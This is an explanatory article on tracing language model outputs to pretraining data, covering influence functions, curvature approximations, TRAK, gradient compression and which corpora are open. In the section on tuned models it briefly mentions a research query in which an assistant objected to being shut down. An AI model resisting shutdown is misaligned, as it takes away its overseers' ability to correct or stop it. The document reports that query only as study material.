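# Tracing language model outputs to pretraining data, and why it depends on the corpus

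## What it means to trace an output to pretraining data

Training data attribution is the study of which documents in a language model's training corpus made the model produce a given output. A language model is a program that continues text, and developers build one by fitting it to a very large collection of documents, the corpus, in a long first phase called pretraining. They can use attribution to look for the source of a false claim or unsafe behavior. It also matters to authors because it could show whose writing an answer draws on.

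Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, gave a model the prompt "Munich Symphony Orchestra originated in the following country:" and the model continued with "Germany". A query is a prompt together with the completion whose origin someone wants to trace. For this query, they ranked all 365 million passages in the model's corpus by an estimate of how much each had pushed the model towards its answer. The top-ranked passage was a catalogue entry for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra, which gave the conductor, label and date but did not mention Munich or Germany.

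### Backing an answer and causing it

Whether "Germany" came from that entry depends on what "came from" means. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) pointed out that two research communities were using "attribution" for unrelated things, and named these corroborative and contributive attribution.

A corroborative attribution identifies a source that supports the output. The source may contain the same words, a paraphrase of them, or something from which the output follows. Because the test compares only the texts, the same sources would support the same answer from a different model. They need not come from the training corpus, and could include an encyclopedia article published after training ended.

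A contributive attribution identifies a training document that affected this particular model's answer, compared with a model trained the same way without that document. A document's influence is how much it changed the probability of the completion, and it can be positive or negative. The Amsterdam entry was estimated to have a large positive influence on "Germany", but it is not a supporting document, meaning one whose text states or backs up the output. A page on the history of the Munich orchestra would be a supporting document even if it had no effect on the model.

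Whether someone needs corroboration or a cause depends on the task. A lawyer checking a machine-drafted contract against local law wants corroboration. A developer whose model repeats a falsehood needs to find what caused it, and a source that refutes the falsehood is little help with that. Some questions need both. Worledge and colleagues suggest one possible test for memorisation, in which a training document should match the output exactly and also have had a large influence on it. The terminology can confuse readers, because Chang and colleagues reserve "attribution" for passages that state the fact and call the causal relation "influence", whereas "training data attribution" nearly always refers to the causal relation.

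### How a corpus turns into a model

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss for one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a better prediction has a lower loss. If the next token is "Germany" and the model gave it a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, it is about 0.11.

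The gradient measures how the loss on a piece of text would change with a small change to each of the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that make it up. Training software computes the gradient on a batch of documents, moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, and goes on to the next batch. Because every step adjusts the same parameters, the finished model doesn't store each document's contribution separately, and attribution has to reconstruct contributions that training didn't record.

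Developers often save copies of a model's parameters during training, called checkpoints. These help with tracing because a document's influence can become harder to detect as training continues. Chang and colleagues suspect that their model learned very early that Munich is in Germany, so passages stating this produce only small gradients in the finished model and can rank below less relevant ones.

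Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text and does little else reliably. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole training sequence for a model family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The base models were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, then 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents. A separate phase, post-training, used example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning to produce an instruction-tuned model, which answers requests. The two phases overlap in content, because the middle stage of base training deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning.

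An instruction-tuned model's answer may come from its post-training data, which complicates tracing it to pretraining data. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) computed document gradients with the Olmo 3 base model, to keep the scores tied to pretraining. They computed query gradients with the instruction-tuned version, which followed their multiple-choice format more reliably. This is an approximation, because the two models are different.

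### The leave-one-out effect

The most direct definition of a document's contribution is the leave-one-out effect: the change in the model's behaviour if one document is removed and the model is trained again. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, write it as

f(θ₋z) − f(θ)

where θ stands for the parameters after training on everything, θ₋z for the parameters after training on everything except document z, and f for whatever behaviour is under study, such as the probability of "Germany". If that probability is 0.62 with the document and 0.60 without it, the leave-one-out effect is −0.02 and the document had a positive influence.

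Two training runs on identical data end with different parameters, because the starting values and the order of the documents vary. Comparing one run that includes a document with one that leaves it out would therefore mix the document's effect with noise, so the definition has to compare averages over many runs of each kind.

Most work uses the loss on the completion as f, which is convenient but does not separate changes in meaning from changes in wording. Worledge and colleagues propose checking whether the content of the answer changes. In their example, a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. If the model without some document answers "at least 3,000 kilometres", the document contributed, because the original claim no longer follows from the new answer. If it answers "3,475,000 metres", the document did not contribute, however much the loss on the original wording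 has changed.

Besides removing a document, a developer could count it slightly more heavily or swap one mixture of sources for another. Matlin and colleagues treat the effects of these changes as separate questions and warn that an estimate made for one does not carry over to the others. This matters in practice because the best-known gradient method, the influence function, starts from a very small change in a document's weight.

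### The linear datamodeling score

Leave-one-out effects are tiny and noisy, so researchers usually evaluate an attribution method by removing many documents at once. To compute the linear datamodeling score, they draw random subsets of the corpus, often half of it each time, train a model from scratch on each subset, and measure the behaviour f. The attribution method's prediction for each subset is the sum of the scores it gave to the documents in that subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the measurements, averaged over many queries. It is 1 if the method puts the subsets in exactly the right order, around 0 if its order is no better than chance, and −1 if the order is reversed.

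Take an invented corpus of six documents to which a method has given these scores for the "Germany" query: A 0.9, B 0.5, C 0.3, D 0.1, E 0.0, F −0.2. Five subsets of three documents might turn out like this:

| Documents kept | Predicted effect (sum of scores) | Predicted rank | Measured probability of "Germany" after retraining | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | 1.5 | 1 | 0.38 | 3 |
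| A, C, F | 1.0 | 2 | 0.46 | 1 |
| B, C, E | 0.8 | 3 | 0.41 | 2 |
| A, E, F | 0.7 | 4 | 0.30 | 4 |
| C, D, F | 0.2 | 5 | 0.12 | 5 |

The differences in rank are 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their squares add up to 6, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 6) / (5 × 24) = 0.7.

The error is in the top row, and it can arise simply because A and B have similar content. B then adds little once A is included, but a sum counts both in full. Matlin and colleagues note that, in general, summed document scores do not equal the effect of a group. A method can therefore be marked down here even if its score for every single document is right. Conversely, a method whose scores are all ten times too large is not marked down, because only the order counts.

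### Why nobody retrains once per document

Both measures require training from scratch, and modern corpora are too large for that. The English part of C4, the public collection of web text that Chang and colleagues used, has 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages, which is small by current standards. The Dolma 3 mix used to train Olmo 3 has about 6 trillion tokens. It repeats the documents its makers rated highly, and after removing the repeats, Matlin and colleagues counted 1,263,587,168 documents.

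Ettinger and colleagues report that base training of their 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days on up to 1,024 graphics processors. Retraining the model once without each unique document would take the same cluster roughly 160 million years. Even that would not be enough, because removing one document would probably change the model less than a new random starting point does. An average C4 passage has about 440 tokens, less than a ten-billionth of the Dolma 3 mix.

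The linear datamodeling score needs far fewer runs, but the five in the table, each on half the corpus, would still take that cluster close to four months. Five runs are also too few for a trustworthy correlation. Chang and colleagues call both kinds of test intractable for full-scale pretraining. Researchers can run them on small models or small corpora, but their claims about large models rest on estimates.

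### Which corpora outsiders can read

Estimating contributive attribution still requires the training documents, and few developers publish them. Many release only the weights, which are the model's finished parameters. According to The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model*, most models described as open-source are open-weight models whose datasets stay private.

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 disclosure criteria. Of the 27 open-weight releases, 23 gave the size of the corpus, one met the criterion for naming its public datasets, and none disclosed enough for an outsider to replicate the data. Newer releases in a model family were not reliably better documented. Meta's report on the first Llama model listed its data sources and their proportions, but the later Llama reports give no equivalent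 breakdown. Even when a developer names a source such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, outsiders may not know which pages it kept or how it cleaned them. The 41 releases are a selected sample that may favour well-documented models, so documentation is probably worse across models as a whole.

The other 14 releases gave substantial access to data and code. They are Pythia, three generations of OLMo, Apertus, BLOOM, Amber, two versions of K2, two Marin models, MAP-Neo, GPT-NeoX and Cerebras-GPT. Attribution research leans most heavily on two of these families:

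- **Pythia** comes from the research group EleutherAI, which distributes the checkpoints and also, as *Learning to Read Out* (2026) records, the training corpus (the Pile) in its shuffled order. A researcher can therefore work out which documents came before a given checkpoint.
- **OLMo** comes from Ai2. For Olmo 3 the institute released the exact training mix, the larger pool of text from which it drew the mix, and all intermediate checkpoints.

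Other corpora are open in a stricter sense, because their licences permit reuse. The Common Pile holds about 1 trillion tokens of English, and Matlin and colleagues consider the models trained on it, along with OLMo and Pythia, suitable for document-level attribution. For *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2026) assembled about 2 trillion tokens in many languages and trained two small models on them. Licensing matters for research because hosts can withdraw a published corpus. Langlais and colleagues list several datasets that were taken down after legal complaints, including Books3, a collection of books used to train many models. Earlier results that depended on such data can no longer be reproduced.

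More open models came out in the second half of 2026. Reuters reported on 3 September (*Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*) that the research institute IFM had released K2 Horizon, six models of up to 375 billion parameters, with data, code and intermediate checkpoints. The same month, the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announced a 16-billion-parameter model, trained on AMD processors, with its data mixtures and checkpoints from every major stage. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) followed in October, with a spreadsheet that identifies the version of every public dataset used. On 30 November, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presented five base models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with intermediate checkpoints and training code. These models are small enough to make repeated training realistic as an experiment. All these descriptions come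 from the developers. All four releases came after Islam and Zaman closed their search on 29 August.

### The rival views

Researchers who have a corpus but cannot retrain on it disagree about what to do instead. Some think the finished model is enough, and use influence functions, which combine the gradients of the document and the query with the curvature of the loss, to predict the effect of a change in the data. Others prioritize coverage and compress the gradient of every document in the corpus, so that they can score each new query against all of them. A third group uses checkpoints or a log of the training steps, because they think a document's effect depends on when the model was trained on it. Some search the corpus for text that matches the output, without using the model, and accept that the documents they find may support the output without having caused it. The most sceptical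 trust only interventions, so they change the data and train again at whatever scale their compute allows.

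## The case for influence functions on the finished model

Nobody can retrain a large model once for each document. Researchers who use influence functions argue that this is unnecessary, because they can estimate the result of retraining from the final parameters. Training moves the parameters towards a low point of the loss. If one document counted slightly less, that low point would move slightly, and researchers can use calculus to find the direction and distance without further training.

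In 1974, Hampel introduced the influence function in robust statistics, which studies how far a few odd observations can distort an estimate. Early applications were small. One from 1980 had 24 observations and 10 parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the method to modern machine learning.

### Deriving the estimate

Let J(θ) be the average loss over all N training documents. Koh and Liang give one document, z, a small extra weight ε, and consider how the best parameters depend on that weight:

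θ(ε) = the θ that minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At ε = 0 this is the trained model, θ\*. Setting ε = −1/N cancels z's share of the average, which is equivalent to removing z from the corpus. Setting ε = 1/N is equivalent to adding a second copy of z.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Write Δ for the movement θ(ε) − θ\*. When ε is small, Δ is small too, and a first-order expansion around θ\* gives

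∇J(θ\*) + HΔ + ε ∇L(z, θ\*) + ε ∇²L(z, θ\*) Δ ≈ 0

H is the Hessian, the matrix describing how the average loss curves around θ\*. The opening term is zero because training reached a minimum. The last term multiplies two small quantities, ε and Δ, so Koh and Liang drop it. Solving for Δ leaves

Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ\*)

The document's gradient determines the direction in which it pushes the parameters, and the inverse Hessian adjusts that push for the curvature of the average loss over the corpus. The parameters move far in directions where the average loss is nearly flat and very little where it rises steeply.

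The chain rule carries this movement over to the query. If f is the log-probability of the query's completion, its change is roughly the gradient of f multiplied by Δ:

f(θ(ε)) − f(θ\*) ≈ ε I(z), where I(z) = −∇f(θ\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ\*)

I(z) is the influence of z on the query, and removing z changes f by about −I(z)/N.

The calculation takes little compute because the product of H⁻¹ and the query's gradient is the same for every document. Software computes this product first, once per query, and then needs only one gradient and one dot product per document.

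Leaving out H⁻¹ would take even less computation, but Koh and Liang found that doing so gives wrong answers. They trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the classifier recognise a test image of a 7, although many of them hurt.

### A worked example

Take a model with a single parameter θ and a corpus of three numbers: 1, 2 and 6. The loss on each number is half the squared difference between it and θ. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so training ends at θ\* = 3. The second derivative of each loss is 1, so H = 1.

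To estimate the effect of removing 6, set ε = −1/3. The gradient of the loss on 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, and the formula gives

Δ ≈ −(−1/3) × 1 × (−3) = −1

The estimated new parameter is 2. Refitting the model to 1 and 2 gives 1.5, an actual shift of −1.5.

Let the query be the number 4, and let f be the loss on it. The gradient of this loss at θ = 3 is 3 − 4 = −1, so the estimated change is (−1) × (−1) = 1. The loss actually rises from 0.5 to 3.125, a change of 2.625. The estimate has the right sign, since removing 6 makes the model worse on 4, but it is well under half the actual change.

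Part of the gap comes from the term that the derivation dropped. Removing 6 also removes a third of the curvature, so the parameter moves further than the estimate based on H. Keeping the term would give the exact shift of −1.5. The rest of the gap comes from treating the query's loss as a straight line. On that line, a shift of −1.5 raises the loss by 1.5, but the actual loss is curved, which adds another 1.125.

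The dropped term matters less as the corpus grows. With N numbers, the estimated shift is (N − 1)/N of the real one, which is two thirds for three numbers and almost exactly 1 for a million. The expansion is therefore unlikely to be the main problem when removing a single document from a web-scale corpus, but it can be a bigger problem when removing a large group. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) showed in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that adding second-order terms brings the estimates for groups closer to the actual effects in linear models.

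### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that the loss has one minimum and that training reached it. Koh and Liang first tested the method on a model that meets both assumptions, a simple ten-way classifier of handwritten digits trained on 55,000 images. The estimates closely matched the results of removing images and retraining.

They then tried a small convolutional network, with 2,616 parameters, whose training had not converged. Estimated and actual changes still had a correlation of 0.86 over the 100 most influential images. This result has a limited scope because they retrained from the finished parameters for 30,000 steps instead of starting from scratch.

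The method also helped find the cause of an error. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict which of about 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital. They first deleted most of the children from the data, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then misclassified many children. Its parameter for being a child did not stand out, since 14 of the 127 features had larger ones. But when they computed influence for one misclassified child, those four training patients each had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient.

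In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Basu, Pope and Feizi tested influence functions on image datasets up to the size of ImageNet. The estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50. Their quality also depended on the test image and on weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small during training.

There are good theoretical reasons to expect influence functions to work poorly on neural networks. A neural network's loss is not convex. It has many minima and can curve downwards in some directions, so the Hessian may have no inverse, or may have negative curvature that makes the formula meaningless. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save money or avoid overfitting, so the gradient ∇J(θ\*), which the derivation takes to be zero, is not zero.

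Suppose training in the worked example had stopped at θ = 2. Continuing on all three numbers would raise the parameter to 3, and continuing without 6 would lower it to 1.5. Comparing 1.5 with the stopped model's 2 gives a shift of −0.5, which understates the effect of removing 6 because it also includes the effect of further training.

### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that the estimates are accurate, but for a different change to the model. They split the mismatch with retraining into five parts:

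- The warm-start gap arises because the formula looks only near the finished parameters, whereas retraining from scratch may reach a different minimum.
- The proximity gap comes from damping, a small number λ added to the curvature so that it has an inverse. Damping has the same effect as penalising parameters for moving away from where they are.
- The non-convergence gap is the effect of further training that the stopped example showed.
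- The linearization error comes from the straight-line expansion.
- The solver error comes from computing the inverse approximately.

In every network they tested, the three gaps accounted for most of the mismatch, and the two errors were small. Bae and colleagues then defined a procedure that has the three gaps built into it, so that only the errors separate it from the influence estimate. They named it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). In the notation that later work uses,

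θ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σ Dᵢ(h(θ, xᵢ), h(θˢ, xᵢ)) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

Here θˢ stands for the parameters at which training actually stopped, and h(θ, xᵢ) for the model's output on training example i. Dᵢ is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far a new output y has moved from the old output yˢ:

Dᵢ(y, yˢ) = Lᵢ(y) − Lᵢ(yˢ) − ∇Lᵢ(yˢ)·(y − yˢ)

This is the loss at the new output minus the loss predicted by a linear approximation around the old output. It is zero when the output has not changed, and it is never negative if the loss is convex in the outputs, as the standard language model loss is.

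The PBRF starts from the finished model and changes the weight of one document, while penalising changes to the model's parameters and to its predictions on the training data. If the document's weight doesn't change (ε = 0), the best parameters are still θˢ, even if training stopped early. Any movement away from θˢ therefore comes from the document, not from unfinished training.

The matching influence estimate replaces H with G + λI, where I is the identity matrix and G is the Gauss–Newton matrix. G keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs, but treats those outputs as linear in the parameters. G has no negative curvature, so G + λI always has an inverse. In the worked example G is 1, and a damping value λ of 1 would halve the estimated shift from −1 to −0.5.

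Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with three kinds of ground truth on handwritten digits, deleting a different image each time. The table gives the rank correlations for the change in test loss.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
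| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The right-hand column supports their claim, though less strongly for LeNet. The left-hand column is just as important, because retraining from scratch is the relevant comparison for a developer who wants to know whether leaving out a document would have prevented an output. On that comparison, the estimates were no better than chance.

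Some of that failure may come from the retraining, since random differences between training runs can hide the effect of a single image. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists this sensitivity to randomness among the reasons researchers increasingly question the leave-one-out effect as a target.

Bae and colleagues argue that many uses of influence functions, such as finding mislabelled examples, do not need an exact leave-one-out effect. I think that is right for mislabelled examples, but it does not show that the same holds for language models.

 

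In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) say they did not test how well the PBRF captures the training effects they ultimately care about. They expect it to miss changes such as the formation of complex circuits or a large-scale rearrangement of what the model has learned, because it stays close to the finished parameters.

Later work has largely adopted the PBRF anyway. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a response to the poor practical performance of the original formula. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped Gauss–Newton calculation as the exact influence for the PBRF, not an approximation to classical influence. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) uses the PBRF as the reference for groups of examples, instead of the response to the reweighted training objective. A good score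 against this reference shows that a method computes the PBRF well, but not that it predicts the effect of retraining.

### Making the curvature affordable with EK-FAC

Grosse and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, applied influence functions to language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest model they had previously been applied to was a vision model with 300 million. For 52 billion parameters, the matrix G would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, which makes it too large to store, let alone invert.

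Koh and Liang had avoided storing the matrix by using an iterative method called LiSSA. Each step takes at least as much compute as a gradient, an accurate answer often takes thousands of steps, and the process must be repeated for every query. Grosse and colleagues instead used eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC), which builds a compact approximation of G once and reuses it. The EK-FAC scores matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA's did and took far less time to compute.

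EK-FAC first ignores any interaction between layers, so that each layer has its own block of G. Take a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs. It has 4 million weights, and its block has 16 trillion entries. The gradient for each weight is the product of one input's activation and the gradient at one output. If activations and output gradients are statistically independent, the block splits into two much smaller matrices:

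G for the layer ≈ A ⊗ S

A holds the average products of pairs of input activations, and S holds the average products of pairs of output gradients. The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. A and S together have only 17 million entries, and the inverse of their Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of their inverses, so each can be inverted separately. So far, this is the older K-FAC method.

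The eigenvalue correction removes some of the error from assuming independence. The matrices A and S each have a set of eigenvectors, and each eigenvector has an eigenvalue that measures its strength. K-FAC pairs an eigenvector of A with one of S and estimates the curvature along the combined direction as the product of their eigenvalues, such as 2 × 3 = 6. If large activations tend to occur with large gradients, the true curvature might be 10. EK-FAC keeps the combined directions but measures the curvature along each one as the average squared size of the gradient in that direction. This adds 4 million numbers for the example layer.

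Language models complicate the calculation because a layer's gradient is a sum over all the tokens in a sequence. Grosse and colleagues treated the tokens as independent when computing A and S, then used the full summed gradients to measure the curvature along each direction.

The correction may matter less in other settings. Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear improvement from it in their experiments and used plain K-FAC. But they worked with compressed gradients and much smaller models, so their result does not rule out a benefit at full scale.

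Grosse and colleagues set the damping for each layer to a tenth of its average curvature. This barely affects a direction of average curvature, which the formula divides by 1.1 times the average instead of the average itself. For a direction with a hundredth of the average curvature, the divisor rises from 0.01 to 0.11 times the average, so the direction's contribution to the score falls elevenfold. The choice of damping therefore affects the ranking of documents, especially those that push the model in directions that the rest of the corpus barely constrains.

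Grosse and colleagues also applied the method only to the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately. They treated everything else as fixed, including the attention layers, through which tokens exchange information. MLP layers hold most of the parameters, and earlier research had located factual knowledge in them, but Grosse and colleagues accept that the restriction probably misses some influence.

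### Searching the corpus

Even with the curvature computed, influence functions still require a gradient for every candidate document. Over a full corpus, this takes as much compute as pretraining, and a naive search would repeat it for each query. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to avoid this.

One approach was to pre-filter the corpus by word overlap with the query, using a variant of BM25, a standard word-matching formula that doesn't use the model. They kept the 10,000 best matches and computed influence only for those. This takes little compute, but it can miss documents that teach the model something relevant in entirely different words. It also makes queries hard to compare, since a difference between their top documents may come from the filter.

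The other was to batch queries. A document's gradient does not depend on the query, so one pass over the documents can serve many queries if all the query gradients fit in memory. Each query gradient is normally as large as the model's weight matrices. Grosse and colleagues compressed the gradients to rank 32, storing each matrix as a sum of 32 simple products of vectors, and found a negligible loss of accuracy. They could then hold hundreds of queries in memory at once.

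With batching, they scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens without any filter. They estimated that, for most queries, about 5 million would be enough to find as many highly influential sequences as the word filter had. But 10 million sequences contain about 5 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the mix that Ai2 used for Olmo 3, so a document may be missing from the top results because it was outside the sample.

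### Attributing a tuned model to its pretraining data

Most people use instruction-tuned models, but influence functions are derived for a single round of training on a single corpus. Many of Grosse and colleagues' queries came from conversations with a tuned assistant, including one in which it objected to being shut down. They computed influence using smaller, pretrained models instead. They warn that the results concern how a response became part of the model's initial repertoire, and cannot explain why the tuned assistant chose it over another.

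In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) took the curvature and document gradients from the base versions of two Cohere Command R models, and the completions and query gradients from the tuned versions. Matlin and colleagues made the same split in their study of social reasoning in Olmo 3. Ruis and colleagues state that this split assumes the curvature of the tuning phase is the identity matrix. They also ignored the tuning data, arguing that tuning mainly strengthens abilities the base model already has.

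Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, derived a formula that drops the identity assumption. They treat tuning as minimising the loss on the tuning data plus a penalty, (α/2)‖θ − θᵖᵗ‖², for moving away from the pretrained parameters θᵖᵗ. Up to sign and a constant factor, the influence of a pretraining document z becomes

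∇f(θᶠᵗ)ᵀ (Hᶠᵗ + αI)⁻¹ (Hᵖᵗ)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θᵖᵗ)

where the labels "pt" and "ft" mark the pretrained and fine-tuned stages. Reading from the right, the document shifts the pretrained parameters, and the extra factor (Hᶠᵗ + αI)⁻¹ determines how much of that shift survives tuning. In directions that the tuning data leave alone, the shift passes through in full. Where the tuning loss curves steeply compared with α, tuning erases most of it. Replacing the extra factor with the identity leaves the calculation that Ruis and colleagues used.

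In the worked example, pretraining leaves the model at 3, and tuning it on the single number 5 with α = 1 moves it to 4. Removing 6 from pretraining shifts the pretrained parameter by an estimated −1, but tuning halves that shift, so the tuned parameter moves by −0.5. Under the identity assumption, the estimate for the tuned parameter would be −1.

Halving every shift would not change the ranking of documents. But in a real model, tuning constrains some directions far more than others, so the identity assumption can rank documents incorrectly. Bao and colleagues report that their formula beat the single-stage version on their own fact-tracing benchmark. They also applied it to dolly-v2-3b, a public instruction-tuned model.

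Ordinary tuning does not include the penalty, which is added afterwards to connect the two stages, and the researcher has to choose the value of α. The formula also has only one tuning stage, whereas Olmo 3 went through several, including reinforcement learning, which does not minimise an average loss over a fixed set of examples as the derivation requires.

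## The case for compressed gradients over the whole corpus

Grosse and colleagues used a careful estimate of the curvature but scored only about 10 million sequences from the corpus. Other researchers accept a cruder score so that they can compute it for every document, because an answer may depend on a few documents that a sample would probably miss.

Suppose an answer depends on 3 documents, and a researcher scores a random 0.5% of the corpus. The chance that the sample contains at least one of the three is 1 − 0.995³, or about 1.5%. If the answer depended on 300 documents, the chance would be about 78%. A small sample can therefore show what kinds of documents influence a model, but it will probably miss the source of a rare claim. Many facts are rare. In the Wikipedia sentences that Chang and colleagues used for one of their tests, the average fact has 2.5 supporting sentences out of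 19.6 million.

Another argument is fairness. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, want to use attribution to credit the people who wrote the training data. They argue that fair valuation has to cover all the data, because writers whose documents fell outside a sample would get nothing.

By one estimate, computing the gradients for a whole pretraining corpus often costs more than $1 million, so it makes sense to do this once, save the gradients and reuse them for every later query. But one gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 32 gigabytes, and saving one for each of the 365 million passages in C4 would take nearly 12 million terabytes, so the gradients have to be made much shorter before they are saved.

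### Random projection

Random projection shortens a gradient while roughly preserving its dot products with other gradients. The software draws a matrix of random numbers with k rows and one column per parameter, and multiplies the gradient by it. Each of the k resulting numbers is a random weighted sum of all the gradient's entries. Johnson and Lindenstrauss proved in 1984 that, with high probability, such a projection changes dot products only slightly.

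The size of the error that compression adds to a dot product depends on k. For two unrelated gradients of length 1, whose true dot product is 0, the error is typically about 1/√k, or 0.004 at k = 65,536. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest score among 365 million unrelated documents will be about 0.023, which would rank above a relevant document whose true score is 0.02. Among 300 unrelated documents, the highest score will be only about 0.011, so a level of compression that works in a small test can fail on a full corpus.

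### TRAK

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) combines random projection with a 1981 formula for logistic regression, a simple classifier. The formula gives a good estimate of how leaving out one training example would change the model, without retraining it. TRAK approximates a neural network as a logistic regression so that the formula applies.

It starts by linearising the model. Close to the final parameters θ\*, the model's output f is approximately a straight-line function of the parameters:

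f(z; θ) ≈ f(z; θ\*) + ∇f(z; θ\*)·(θ − θ\*)

Under this approximation the network behaves like a logistic regression whose input, for each example, is the gradient ∇f instead of the original text or image. For f, Park and colleagues use the log-odds of the correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability. They then project each gradient to a short vector φ and score training example i for query q as

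φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)

Each row of Φ is the projected gradient of one training example. The autocorrelation matrix ΦᵀΦ records which of the k coordinates tend to be large, and which tend to be large together. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight of directions that many examples share, which is the role of the inverse curvature in an influence function. ΦᵀΦ is only k × k, so it is feasible to invert. The factor 1 − pᵢ gives low scores to examples that the model already predicts confidently.

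The 1981 formula has two further terms, which Park and colleagues dropped because they made little difference in experiments.

Park and colleagues then average the scores over several models, each trained on a random part of the data, to smooth out the random differences between training runs. Finally, they shrink all the scores towards zero and set the smallest to zero. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) points out that this last step assumes that only a small subset of the training data meaningfully affects any one prediction. The sampling argument depends on much the same assumption.

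TRAK's linear datamodeling scores were comparable to those of datamodels on image classifiers and a fine-tuned BERT model, and TRAK took over 100 times less compute on average. Datamodels need more because they fit their scores to the results of thousands of training runs. The largest text generator in the TRAK experiments had 300 million parameters, and Park and colleagues traced its outputs to its fine-tuning data, not its pretraining corpus. TRAK also averages over several models, which is impractical when a single pretraining run takes weeks, although they allow checkpoints from one run instead.

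### Projecting from two sides

The projection matrix P has a column for every parameter, so it can be far larger than the model. Choe and colleagues calculate that projecting the gradients of an 8-billion-parameter model to about 4,000 dimensions would take a 128-terabyte matrix.

Their method, LoGra, avoids this by relying, like EK-FAC, on the fact that each token's gradient in a layer is the product of two vectors, the input activations a and the output gradients g. LoGra compresses the two vectors separately and multiplies them afterwards:

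projected gradient = Σₜ (P_in aₜ) ⊗ (P_out gₜ)

The layer in the EK-FAC example has 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs. To compress its gradient to 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, LoGra needs one matrix of 64 × 1,000 and one of 64 × 4,000, a total of 320,000 numbers. An ordinary projection of the layer's 4 million weights needs about 16 billion. LoGra also doesn't have to build the full gradient. For the whole 8-billion-parameter model, the projection matrices shrink from 128 terabytes to about 1 gigabyte. Chang and colleagues credit the same idea to a 2020 paper by Pruthi and colleagues.

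The projection may discard information needed for the score. Choe and colleagues argue that influence functions already ignore much of this information, because damping reduces the contribution of directions in which the loss is nearly flat. A projection can drop those directions altogether. This assumes that nothing important lies in them, which may not hold for facts. Chang and colleagues suspect that a model's knowledge of a great many separate people and places is difficult to compress. The scores for their 8-billion-parameter model were still improving at the largest projection they could run.

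Choe and colleagues report up to 6,500 times the throughput of EK-FAC on Llama 3 8B Instruct. They measured this on a dataset of 1 billion tokens, less than a hundredth the size of C4.

### From 300 candidates to 19.6 million

Chang and colleagues tested how TRAK performs as the set of candidates grows. For each factual query, the method had to find a Wikipedia sentence that states the fact. They measured performance by mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1/rank across queries, where rank is the position of the first supporting sentence. A method scores 1 if that sentence always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

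Earlier work had hidden the supporting sentences among 300 distractors per query. In that setting, a replication of TRAK scored 0.401, similar to the result Park and colleagues had published. Against all 19.6 million sentences, it scored 0.001.

They attribute most of the collapse to two design choices. First, for text, TRAK applies the factor 1 − p once per passage, using the average probability over its tokens. Applying it to each token separately gave a mean reciprocal rank of 0.122, compared with 0.001 for the per-passage version. Second, TRAK does not adjust for the size of a document's gradient.

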